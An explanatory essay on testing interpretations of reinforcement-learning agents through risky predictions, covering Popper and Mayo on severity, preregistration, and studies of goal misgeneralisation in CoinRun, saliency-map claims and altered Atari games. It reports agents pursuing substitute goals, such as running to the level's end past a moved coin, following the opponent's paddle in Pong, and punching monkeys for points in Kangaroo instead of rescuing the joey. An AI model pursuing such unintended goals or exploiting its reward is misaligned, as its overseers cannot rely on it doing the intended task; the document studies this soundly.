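The philosopher Karl Popper argued for this kind of test in *Science* (1957), a lecture on what makes a theory scientific. He held that a confirmation should count only if it results from a risky prediction, meaning one where, "unenlightened by the theory in question", we should have expected something incompatible with the theory. His model case was Einstein's prediction that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, which hardly anyone else would have expected. He contrasted this with the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained a child's case in terms of inferiority feelings without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his experience of a thousand such cases, and Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this one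 to the count.

It is easy to explain an agent's behaviour in a way that fits any outcome. "It likes the pill but sometimes gets distracted" fits a walk to either end of the maze, so neither outcome supports it. Specific predictions are better tests. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) repeats an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which one forecaster says that it will rain on three days next month and another names the three days. In a month of 30 days, 4,060 different patterns of rain would make the first forecast correct, but only one would make the second correct. Predicting that the agent will walk past the pill to the right-hand end in at least nine runs out of ten is therefore much better than predicting that it will behave differently in the new maze.

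The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo turned Popper's idea into a requirement on the test itself. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) states that data support a claim only if the claim agrees with the data and, with high probability, would not have passed so well if it were false. In the earlier illustrative example, the claim is that the agent seeks pills. A floor-follower would reach the pill 99% of the time in an ordinary maze, so that test has only a 1% chance of exposing it. In the maze where the floor leads away from the pill, the chance is 99%. Passing the ordinary test is therefore weak evidence that the agent seeks pills. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) takes the same approach to algorithms that make predictions about people. It treats "this algorithm predicts what it is supposed to predict" as a hypothesis and designs a procedure that should catch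 most of the algorithms for which that is false.

Mayo and van Dongen's group disagree about whether likelihood ratios are an adequate measure of such a test. Van Dongen and colleagues, criticising Mayo's earlier work, argued that a test is severe only relative to particular alternatives, so a researcher has to name them. If the claim is "90% of swans are white", one white swan rules out "all swans are black" but is only weak evidence against "fewer than 80% are white". Mayo objected in the 2025 article that the better of two claims may still be very poorly tested. One white swan infinitely favours the 90% claim over "all swans are black", but it barely tests the 90% figure. Both positions support much the same maze design, one in which the account and its rivals would lead to clearly different behaviour. They differ on how much to conclude from the result. Mayo's warning seems more useful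 here, because an account of an agent nearly always has rivals that nobody has listed.

A researcher can always list one rival account, the forecast of someone who has only watched the agent from the outside. Suppose a colleague has seen agent A collect the pill in a thousand ordinary mazes. The colleague would confidently forecast that it will go to the pill in the next maze. If a researcher who has studied the network's channels makes the same correct forecast, the result is no evidence that studying the channels helped. To get such evidence, the researcher needs a maze where studying the channels leads to a forecast the colleague would not have made.

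An agent's past behaviour can partly predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what an agent may do there, given only its past behaviour and the assumption that an internal model of the world guides it. The paper presents these bounds as a theoretical limit on prediction from behaviour alone. Where the bounds allow several actions, an account that correctly predicts which one the agent takes adds information that the bounds don't provide.

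Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, reach a similar position from the study of neural networks. They imagine a translation system whose training data mention only male doctors and no other men, and a neuron that makes the system choose the masculine article in Spanish. The neuron might respond to doctors or to men. Both readings fit every ordinary sentence, so repeating the check on more of them can't tell the readings apart. Only sentences where the readings differ, such as one about a female doctor, can show whether the system infers gender from profession.

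The researcher also has to measure a behaviour that the rival accounts predict differently. In another experiment by Déletang and colleagues, the agent sometimes needed a key to open a door between it and the reward. They trained one agent with the door sometimes open and sometimes shut, and another with the door always shut. When the door was open, both agents collected the reward with probability 0.995, so a researcher who recorded only the reward would have found no difference. But the agent trained only with shut doors fetched the unneeded key with probability 0.996, while the other fetched it with probability 0.513. The second figure is still rather high, because the team described that agent as appearing to fetch the key only when the door was shut.

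### Writing the prediction down first

A path through a maze has many features, such as its length, its turns, where the agent hesitates and what it passes. Suppose a researcher checks 20 independent features after the run, and each has a 5% chance of fitting a false account by luck. The chance that at least one fits is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A researcher who reports only the features that fit would therefore make a false account look successful more often than not.

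The likelihood ratio doesn't show whether a hypothesis was written after the path was observed. Mayo quotes the statistician George Barnard's remark that there is always a rival hypothesis on which things had to turn out the way they did. Such a hypothesis gives the observed path a probability of 1, which is higher than under any account that allows for other paths. A reader who sees the ratio in the final write-up, but doesn't know that the hypothesis came after the path, has no way to discount it.

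People disagree about whether it matters that a hypothesis came before the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the disagreement to the nineteenth century, when John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction imaginary. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some independent reason for it, and that this reason makes the hypothesis more credible. Fitting a hypothesis to the data afterwards is also clearly fine in some cases. If someone draws many tickets from an urn and 30% are black, they have good evidence that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black, even though they built that hypothesis from the data.

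Patrick Maher's coin example shows what a prediction can add. One person watches 99 coin tosses, writes them down and guesses that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results before the first toss, ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Almost anyone would rather bet with the second person, who evidently has some reliable way of telling how the coin will land. Similarly, a team provides evidence about its way of reading channels, which it will want to use on other agents, if it correctly forecasts an agent's path from the agent's channels, but not if it only explains the path afterwards.

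Rubin (2025) raises a sharper objection, that registering a plan in advance does not make it easier to judge how severe a test was in Popper's sense, nor in Mayo's if researchers may depart from the plan when the data seem to call for it. Such departures raise the rate of false positives by an unknown amount. This is a serious problem in a psychology experiment that took a year and can't easily be repeated, but less so for an agent in a simulator. If the first runs show that the plan was bad, for instance because the agent gets stuck on a wall, the researcher can write a new prediction and test it on fresh seeds the same afternoon. The record should then include the abandoned plan.

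The researcher should write down the new environment, the behaviour to measure, how often each account predicts it will occur, the number of runs, and the result that would count as a failure. People most often leave the last item vague, and without it no result can show that the prediction was wrong.

### What a failed prediction refutes

"The agent seeks pills" implies that the agent will reach the pill in a new maze only if the agent can recognise the pill there and get to it, and the researcher changed nothing else that matters. If the agent doesn't reach the pill, either the claim or at least one of these assumptions is false, but the failure alone doesn't show which.

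One more experiment by Déletang and colleagues shows how awkward this can be. They trained an agent to collect a reward in a square room, with the reward always in the southern quarter. When they moved the reward, its success rate depended on where they put it:

| Where the team put the reward | Probability that the agent collected it |
|---|---|
| South | 0.986 |
| West | 0.711 |
| East | 0.507 |
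| North | 0.230 |

"It seeks the reward" predicts success everywhere, and 0.230 is a clear failure. "It goes to the south" doesn't fit well either, because the agent collected the reward in the west about seven times in ten. The team read the gradual decline as partial generalisation, which would mean that the agent was still pursuing the reward but was less and less able to reach it. Their model recorded only whether the agent collected the reward. The agent's route would help to decide between the accounts, because an agent that heads straight for the empty southern quarter is competently pursuing a place, whereas one that wanders about the room is lost.

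A researcher can reduce this ambiguity with control runs, in which every account predicts the same behaviour. If the agent walks to a pill in the north of an otherwise empty room, it can see and reach the pill. If it later fails to do so when there is something tempting in the south, an inability to see the pill is a less likely explanation. Changes that alter more than the researcher intended need separate checks.

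When a prediction fails, researchers may be tempted to save the account by adding an excuse. Popper accepted that this is always possible, but thought it lowered the theory's scientific standing. The excuse may still be true. For example, it is reasonable to suggest that the agent missed the pill because it is hard to see against grass. This implies that the agent will find a brighter pill on the same grass, which the researcher can test by building that maze. If the excuse implies nothing except the failure it was invented to explain, it is sensible to count the account as refuted.

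### Ablation and environment change side by side

Changing the environment and ablating part of the network test different parts of an account. An environment change tests what the agent will do, and a correct prediction doesn't show that the network works the way the researcher thinks. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small language-model-style networks on simple tasks where several rules fit the training data perfectly but gave different answers on new data. By inspecting internal patterns on ordinary inputs only, they correctly predicted which rule each network would follow on new inputs. But ablating the patterns showed that a pattern could suppress the rule whose use it predicted. The obvious explanation, that the pattern produces the rule, was therefore wrong even though the predictions were right.

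Ablation has the opposite limitation. It can show that a part of the network matters, but not what the agent would do in an environment where things that used to occur together no longer do. Lee and colleagues list other problems with internal edits in general: one edit often affects several behaviours, an edit that works on one input may not work on a similar one, and several internal features may seem to control the same behaviour.

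| | Ablation | Environment change |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher alters | Activations or weights, so the functions $M$ or $A$ | The world or how it appears to the agent, so $w$, $W$ or $O$ |
| What stays fixed | The inputs at the moment of the edit, and the rules of the environment | Every weight, and every step by which the network turns inputs into actions |
| What a positive result supports | The behaviour depends on that part of the network, on the inputs tested | The account predicts behaviour where the tested rivals fail |
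| How it typically fails | Other parts compensate, the edit damages general machinery, or it creates activations that never occur naturally | An unlisted rival makes the same prediction, the agent can't perceive or handle the change, or the forecast is right and the proposed mechanism is wrong |

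## What did moving the coin show about a network that had already been interpreted?

When other researchers moved the coin in 2021, the CoinRun network that the 2020 team had partly blinded to buzzsaws ran past it. By that team's measurements, the network had a coin detector that raised its estimate of how well the level would go, which would naturally suggest that the agent goes after coins.

### How the team measured what the coin detector did

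Attribution divides one output of a network, here the value estimate, among the activations that produced it. Since CoinRun's only reward is a fixed amount for reaching the coin, this estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will complete the level, reduced slightly for delay.

Let $A(x)$ be the activations of one layer for the picture $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the value estimate. A simple method takes the gradient of $F$, which is the rate at which the estimate rises with each activation, and multiplies it by the activation. But the gradient at the current activations may differ from the gradient at lower ones. Integrated gradients therefore averages it along a straight path from zero:

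$$\text{attribution}(x) = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all the activations grow together from zero to their actual values. The $\odot$ means that each activation is multiplied by its own average gradient. These products add up to $F(A(x)) - F(0)$, the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate with the whole layer at zero.

In an invented example, a network's value estimate, in per cent, is $90 + 2cw$, where $c$ is 1 if a coin is in view and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is defined the same way for a long wall. The estimate is 90 with neither in view and 92 with both. The gradient is $2w$ for the coin and $2c$ for the wall. Both gradients are 2 at the end of the path, so the simple method assigns the coin and wall a total of 4 points, although the estimate rose by only 2. Along the path, each gradient rises steadily from 0 to 2 and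 averages 1, so integrated gradients assigns 1 point to each, which matches the total rise of 2.

The team computed attributions for a few thousand images and compressed the 32 channels into a few directions that carried most of the attribution. They labelled each direction by looking at the image patches that activated it most. One direction responded to coins and usually had positive attribution, while buzzsaws and enemies usually had negative attribution. A mistake by the coin detector supported its label. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, looked enough like a coin to activate the detector, which raised the estimate from 95% to 98% for a single step.

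### Coins come with walls

The team also noticed attributions with the wrong sign. In one picture, the buzzsaw direction had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right beside it. Their best guess was that this happened because some features occur together. For example, every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. If the value estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or 3 for the coin and −1 for the wall, and produce much the same output.

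The first two rows below are the team's example, with a starting value of 90 added. The other two are further possibilities.

| Value estimate (%) | Credit to coin, wall | Both in view | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 + c + w$ | 1, 1 | 92 | 91 | 91 |
| $90 + 3c - w$ | 3, −1 | 92 | 93 | 89 |
| $90 + 2w$ | 0, 2 | 92 | 90 | 92 |
| $90 + 2cw$ | 1, 1 | 92 | 90 | 90 |

All four networks assign a value of 92 to the end of an ordinary level, so training on ordinary levels doesn't favor any of them. Their values differ when the coin is away from the wall. The second network assigns a higher value to a coin in the middle of a level than to the end of the level, and the third assigns that coin no value.

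Attribution can distinguish some of these networks, but not the first from the last. It gives the coin 1 point of credit in both, although a coin by itself raises the value estimate in the first and has no effect in the last. The path from zero increases the coin and wall activations together, so it never includes a case where one is high and the other is zero. The misread yellow-brown shape doesn't distinguish the two networks either, because it was next to a wall. All of this concerns the value estimate, which doesn't determine the agent's moves.

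### The coin moves and the agent doesn't follow

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) moved the coin in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later retitled *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place at the far right, then tested them on levels with the coin at a random place the agent could reach. The interpretations "it goes to the coin" and "it goes to the end of the level" predict the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in the tests. The agents generally ignored the coin and carried on competently to the end, though they sometimes ran into the coin by accident.

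These were new agents, so the result might not have applied to the network from 2020. In their forum post about the work, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr (Koch's username) and Langosco (2021) reported that the published 2020 network behaved the same way when they ran it in their changed game.

How often an agent gets the coin is a poor guide to whether it wants it, because the coin often lies on the way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and found that their agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. That looks like a partial success for the coin account until one sees their baseline, a program that cycled through three rightward moves without looking at anything. It collected the coin 55.50% of the time. The gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to put down to chance over so many levels, but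 Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent was simply better at avoiding monsters and lava. (Their rates can't be compared directly with those of the original study, which used a different baseline.)

A cleaner control hides only the coin and leaves the agent's skill unchanged. Shah and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with a different algorithm and a network that had memory, using 10 random seeds and 1,000 test levels for each. Agents trained with the coin at the end of the level earned nearly the same reward from moved coins whether the coins were visible or invisible. If the agents had been steering towards coins even some of the time, hiding the coins should have lowered their reward.

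Armstrong and colleagues provide some evidence that the moved coins were not simply too hard to reach. Their algorithm inferred two candidate rewards, a human chose one, and they gave a second agent further training with it. That agent collected 71.70% of the moved coins. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it, while the retrained agent turned back and got it.

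### Failing to cope and pursuing something else

Koch and colleagues distinguished two ways an agent could fail to get the coin. They counted it as a failure of capability if the agent died, for example in a pit, or got stuck, and so reached neither the coin nor the end. They counted it as a failure of objective if the agent ran past the coin and reached the end. Slides by Langosco and colleagues illustrate a capability failure with an agent whose input image they had corrupted by changing the contrast.

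The later version of the paper makes the distinction precise for a small grid, using a method from Laurent Orseau and others that compares two explanations of a path. In the "agent" explanation, the path heads for some square, with occasional random steps, and the calculation averages over every square that could be the target. In the "device" explanation, each move follows a fixed rule that depends only on the kind of square in front of the mover, and the calculation averages over all such rules.

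Koch and colleagues tried this on paths they had scripted. After the goal had moved, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path straight to the old position was an agent, and the same probability for a path to the new position. A path that wandered at random, meant to imitate a policy that had memorised a single route, scored 0.07. So the method can detect that a path is aimed at something without being given the target in advance. A failure to reach the intended goal then counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the path was aimed somewhere else.

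The method hasn't replaced counting deaths and finished levels in CoinRun. It needs a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and the researchers say this list is hard to write and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments. Counting outcomes is cruder, because an agent that wanders aimlessly but happens to finish would be counted as pursuing the end of the level, although that can't happen very often in CoinRun, with its pits and monsters.

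### A few moved coins in training

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin at a random place in 0%, 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. As the share rose, the agents ran past the coin less often in the test. adamShimi, a commenter on the forum post, read their graph as showing that 2% was enough to cut these failures to about a third, while failures of capability became more common. adamShimi guessed that a few moved coins teach the agent that running right isn't enough before it can do anything more complicated.

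It's surprising that moving the coin in 2% of training levels had such a large effect. An agent that ignores coins still collects 59% of moved ones, by Armstrong and colleagues' figure, so ignoring coins lowers the success rate in training by at most 0.02 × 41%, or about 0.8 percentage points. But the 2020 network failed in only about 0.7% of ordinary levels. For an agent that good, losing 0.8 points would roughly double its failures, so training had an error to correct.

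The wrong goal may survive training when pursuing it lowers the average score too little for training to correct. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose every level's score lies between 0 and 1, the intended goal and a substitute lead to different behaviour in a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels, and training finds some policy whose average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. A policy that scores zero on the levels where the goals differ and is perfect on the rest falls short of the best average by at most $\alpha$. So if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training may end with a policy that pursues the substitute. If the goals also differ in a fraction $\beta$ of later levels, and pursuing the substitute can lower the score by more than $C$ in each of these, the policy's average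 shortfall across the later levels can exceed $\beta C$.

The theorem doesn't give the value of $\varepsilon$ for a real training run, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the threshold at which the problem went away in three small mazes. When the cheese was nearly always in one corner, agents kept going there until about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. A task with keys and chests also needed about 10%. When the cheese nearly always lay on a dish, 1% was enough. They describe 2% as sufficient to prevent the failure in CoinRun, which is a slightly stronger claim than that it cut the failure to a third. The figure clearly doesn't carry over to other games.

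Another experiment used an automatic procedure that favoured training levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. In the corner task, agents trained this way learned to go to the cheese when only 1% of the original levels placed it outside the corner. This is good evidence that the rarity of such levels had caused the problem.

Agents also learned to cope with coins anywhere in a level when Shah and colleagues moved every training coin only slightly, placing it at random within the last fifth of its level. To know what a CoinRun agent pursues, a researcher therefore needs to know about even small irregularities in its training levels.

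### Looking for the coin detector again

jbkjr and Langosco then used the 2020 team's own tools to find out why the agent ignored the coin. They computed attributions on levels with the coin moved, and the coin generally no longer received positive credit. They also repeated the search for directions. The original search had found one that clearly picked out coins, but on the changed levels coins appeared in several directions, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. They called these results somewhat inconclusive.

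The most detailed reply came from Jacob Hilton, who had led the 2020 work. Hilton had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level, but questioned what the new attributions showed. The 2020 network learned on the original version of CoinRun, which displays the agent's speed as grey squares in a corner of the picture. The moved-coin levels came from a later version without the squares, so the test had changed both the coin's position and the speed display. The missing squares matter because the coin direction also responded strongly to them when the agent was running right at full speed.

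Hilton's other main point was that jbkjr and Langosco had used the changed levels both to choose the directions and to measure their attribution. In a simplified, invented example, the method keeps the four directions with the most attribution. The coin direction has an attribution of 3.0 on ordinary levels and ranks first. On changed levels it has 0.5 and ranks fifth, behind walls, buzzsaws, enemies and boxes. The search then returns no coin direction, and the researcher concludes that the network has no clean coin detector there. But the detector may still activate on every coin and be missing from the list only because the researcher used attribution on the changed levels, the quantity being studied, to choose which directions to keep.

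To avoid this circularity, a researcher can choose the directions on ordinary levels, then keep them fixed while measuring their activation and attribution on the changed levels. If the coin direction no longer activates where the coin is, the earlier layers have stopped detecting the coin in its new surroundings. If it activates as before but gets little attribution, the later layers have stopped using it. Hilton expected a mixture of both. The grey squares also need a control, such as simply moving the coin in the original version of the game.

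Hilton also pointed out that the pictures used for labelling can mislead. They show the patches that activate a direction most, so coins may appear in most of a direction's pictures even if it gives them only a small weight. In the 2020 analysis, one direction often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw near them, although every example picture contained a buzzsaw.

### From detector to estimate to action

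A direction can be correctly labelled a coin detector because coins activate it, even if the agent does not pursue the coin. The detector might have little influence on the value estimate once the coin is away from the wall, and the policy might not depend on it at all. The same team found detectors for coins and buzzsaws by the same method. The agent hit buzzsaws far more often when the team made them invisible, but almost nothing changed when Shah and colleagues made coins invisible to their own agents.

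For the later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues tested the value estimate without choosing any directions. They took 950 pictures from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view, and averaged the estimate for each combination of stage and coin presence. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Their agent therefore resembles the third network in the table above, where only the wall counts. They trained this agent themselves, so the 2020 network's estimate may have depended on coins more than theirs did.

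Moving the coin could not show whether the agent was pursuing the end wall or just moving right, so they built levels where the agent could pass through the wall. An agent that pursues the wall should stop there or come back to it, while one that just moves right should keep going. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent passed through and kept going in all 114 runs that reached it, so the true rate of stopping is unlikely to be above about 3%. The coin therefore earned the reward, the wall raised the value estimate, and the policy moved right, but nobody could have told these apart in ordinary levels.

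Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, offer an explanation based on the network's activations. They trained a second policy to decide, at each step, whether a coin-ignoring agent should act or hand over to an expert that had trained with moved coins. When this second policy received the raw image, it called the expert in 11.4% of steps with a coin in view and in no steps without one. When it received only the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer, it called the expert in 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without, and did so near ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

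This suggests that the information was missing but doesn't quite show it. Many of the moved coins lay on ledges, so asking for help at ledges worked very well, and the policy had little to gain from learning to look for coins. The result also concerns a layer near the output, whereas the 2020 team found their coin detector in an earlier layer. A network could detect coins there and discard the information later because running right doesn't require it. A more direct test would train a simple classifier to tell from the late activations alone whether a coin is in view. Failure would support Trinh and colleagues, while success would mean that the coin is represented and leave unexplained why the policy doesn't use it.

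## How can a test environment mislead the person who built it?

When researchers moved the coin for the 2020 CoinRun network, they also accidentally removed the on-screen speed display. This mistake is easy to make because the builder thinks about coins and walls, while the agent receives only pixels. Some of the best evidence on what goes wrong comes from Atari games, old console games that researchers often use to train agents.

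### Changing the picture and changing the game

An Atari game keeps a record of its current state, such as where each object is. A drawing routine turns that state into a picture, and the agent's network turns the picture into an action. A researcher can therefore alter either the picture or the state behind it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, sort such changes into three kinds:

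- A distortion changes the pixels but not the state of the game. An example is noise too faint for a person to notice, which can still change the network's output.
- A semantics-preserving change alters the state but keeps the concept that the researcher is studying. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. If the researcher mirrors the wall of bricks from left to right, a tunnel through it is still a tunnel.
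- A fat-hand change alters the state and, unintentionally, other things that matter. Teleporting the player to a new position also changes its distance from every enemy.

Whether a change preserves the condition being tested depends on the question. Mirroring the bricks preserves "there is a tunnel" but not "there is a tunnel on the right".

Changing the game's state is usually cleaner than painting over pixels. Suppose a researcher covers Breakout's ball with a grey patch. The game never draws grey patches, so the network may respond to the patch rather than to the missing ball. The ball also remains in the game's state and will still bounce off the paddle. If the researcher instead moves the ball in the state, the game draws an ordinary picture and play continues from the new position. Atrey and colleagues did this with Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games that let a researcher set any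 part of the state. A researcher can still set up a state that normal play never reaches, so the scene may be unfamiliar to the network.

### From a heat map to a claim that can fail

Atrey and colleagues wanted to test explanations based on saliency maps, which colour each part of the picture by how much it seems to affect the network's output. One method blurs a small patch and measures how much the output changes, while another paints over a whole object in the background colour. Most such edits distort the picture, yet people use the maps to draw conclusions about concepts such as aiming.

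In 11 of the 90 papers they surveyed, they found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps. All 46 treated the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence. For one of those, a team placed an extra pellet beside a path that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had taken in training. The agent repeated its old moves and left the pellet uneaten, which supported the team's suspicion that it had memorised them. By contrast, it is hard to think of an observation that would contradict another paper's description of a diver in the game Seaquest as "noticed in the saliency map but misunderstood as an enemy".

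Atrey and colleagues recommend that claims about an agent specify which concepts are salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. They then tested three claims of this form.

The first interpretation was based on the saliency of the bricks around a partly finished tunnel in Breakout. It held that the agent had learned to recognise the tunnel and hit the ball towards it. If so, the tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. But it became less salient when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left, and more salient when they shifted them to the right. Because the paddle had been on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the tunnel's saliency still depended on its location. This undermines the saliency map as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels. The agent may still aim at them, because the researchers didn't measure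 where the ball went.

The second claim concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Perhaps the agent was using the score as a guide to where it was in a memorised route. The team altered the display in four ways: resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. Each change affected how much reward the agent earned, typically because it died early, while the saliency of the score stayed nearly the same. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, so even the strongest accounts for under 8% of the variation. (The main text calls all but one of these correlations statistically insignificant. The appendix gives very small p-values for three of the four, but the correlations are weak either way.)

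So the display did influence the agent's behaviour, and the saliency map was a poor guide to how. But this doesn't establish that the agent used the score to find its place. A score that keeps dropping to zero never occurs in normal play, and it might disrupt a network that didn't rely on the score.

The third claim was that the Amidar agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. The team moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away, and distance had no detectable effect on saliency for any of the five enemies (correlations between −0.063 and 0.039). In ordinary play, one enemy's saliency had fallen with distance (correlation −0.275), but this relationship disappeared when the team set the distance themselves. As with the tunnel, the experiment left open the separate question of whether the agent avoids nearby enemies.

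### Following the wrong paddle

In Pong, the agent and an opponent controlled by the game each move a paddle up and down to return a ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose decisions people can read. It lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations between them, such as distances, and chooses an action with a decision tree. The tree for Pong relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

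An agent can play by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball because the game moves that paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. An agent that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent would therefore make almost the same moves in ordinary play. Saliency maps of conventional agents didn't help to tell which one an agent was following, since they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

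The team made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Conventional agents trained on ordinary Pong then did only about as well as random play. On its own, this could just mean that a screen with one paddle confuses them. But after the team removed the opponent from the readable agent's list of objects and retrained it, the agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible, so the game can be played without seeing the opponent.

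A second version, LazyEnemy, is a better test because everything stays visible. The opponent freezes after returning the ball and moves again only when the ball is coming back to it, so its position no longer shows where the ball is while the ball is heading for the agent. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tried this on agents from six training algorithms in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so the agent's score minus the opponent's ranges from −21 to 21. This difference fell from 19 to −15 for agents trained with DQN and from 18 to −15 for those trained with PPO. Agents from three other algorithms also went from winning to losing heavily. For agents trained with IMPALA, it fell from 9 to 6, which is within the uncertainty of the measurement. "Pong agents follow the opponent" is therefore a fair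 summary for five of the algorithms but probably wrong for IMPALA.

The score is also an indirect measure of what the paddle follows. A more direct test, which these papers don't report, would hold the opponent 20 pixels above the ball whenever the ball is heading for the agent. An agent that copies the opponent should then miss by roughly 20 pixels, always on the same side, which a merely confused agent wouldn't be expected to do.

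### What a lower score can mean

LazyEnemy belongs to *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), a collection of altered Atari games. The games' original source code isn't public, so HackAtari alters a game's memory while it runs. These edits can fail silently. For example, Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells, but ignores and overwrites any change to one of them. A researcher who edited only that cell would be testing the agent on ordinary Pong, and might conclude that the agent didn't need the opponent.

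Blüml and colleagues used the collection to make games simpler, for example by stopping the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road. They had about 130 people each practise one of 15 games and then play both the original and an altered version. People did better on 13 of the 15 altered games, while even the IMPALA agents lost more than half their performance on 10. The researchers conclude that the agents had learned shortcuts, since the games had not become harder.

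The human results do show that most of the altered games were no harder for people. They don't show why a network failed. The HackAtari paper has a useful additional control, which is to train new agents on the altered game and see how well they do. These are its average scores for PPO agents:

| Game and change | Original game | Altered game | Altered game, after training on it | Altered game, random play |
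|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent freezes after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −20.1 |
| Boxing, player can use only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | −10.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 135 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new agents did well in the first three games, so a network of this kind can play the altered versions, and the original agents' drop must come from what they had learned. In the last two games, the new agents also scored 0, so the original agents' score of 0 is very weak evidence about what they had learned.

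In the game Kangaroo, the player guides a mother kangaroo up to her captive joey and earns points on the way for punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys brings 4.5 times as many points as the rescue, so an agent that stays at the bottom and punches is responding to the reward it was given. Without the monkeys, that agent would score 0, but so would one that tried to reach the joey and had never learned the climb, so the score wouldn't distinguish them. New agents did learn to reach the joey when the team started them on randomly chosen floors with no enemies. A fairer test of the original agent would therefore start it a short climb from the joey.

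### Unfamiliar scenes

In one altered version of Boxing, the only change is that the player's character is red. The DQN agents' score fell from 92 to −2, and the PPO agents' from 99 to −1. The networks probably used colour to locate their own character and could no longer find it, so the drop is weak evidence that they had never been trying to hit their opponent. PPO agents that received simple masks marking where the objects were, instead of the raw picture, scored 96 with either colour.

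Unfamiliarity is the most common problem with changed environments, because any environment that can distinguish between interpretations is at least somewhat new to the agent. Almost any strange scene can make an agent do worse, so it helps to predict a specific, competent behaviour rather than a failure.

The other remedy is a matched control, a change about as unusual as the one being tested but for which all the accounts predict the same behaviour. In Pong, a researcher could recolour the opponent's paddle and let it follow the ball as usual. If the agent plays normally against the recoloured paddle but fails when the paddle freezes, a general sensitivity to changes in the opponent is a less likely explanation. The match is never perfect, because there is no agreed way to measure how unusual an image is to a network, so two or three different controls are better than one.

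### Two changes at once

The altered version of Bank Heist adds police cars that constantly chase the player and raises the reward for robbing a bank. People scored slightly lower on it than on the original. That could mean the police barely hindered them, or that they robbed far fewer banks and the larger rewards made up for most of the loss. In the tests by Blüml and colleagues, all five kinds of agent that played from the ordinary game picture scored 0. The agents couldn't have learned from the larger reward, because their networks were fixed, but it would have raised their scores if they had robbed any banks.

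The researcher can control for this by making each change separately. Two changes require four versions of the game: the original, one with only the police, one with only the larger rewards, and one with both. If the changes can't be separated, as when moving an enemy closer also blocks a corridor, the researcher can look for other positions that block the same corridor at different distances.

### Memory of earlier changes

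Atrey and colleagues worked with networks that had no internal memory, and they warn that repeated changes would not work well with agents that have one. If a researcher moves the cross in a maze five times during one episode, then by the fifth move the agent's memory contains traces of the other four, and its behaviour may reflect a history that would not occur in a normal episode.

Even agents without internal memory can have this problem briefly. Atari agents usually receive the last four frames together so they can tell which way things are moving. If the researcher teleports an enemy mid-run, the next few inputs show it in both places, as though it had crossed the screen in an instant.

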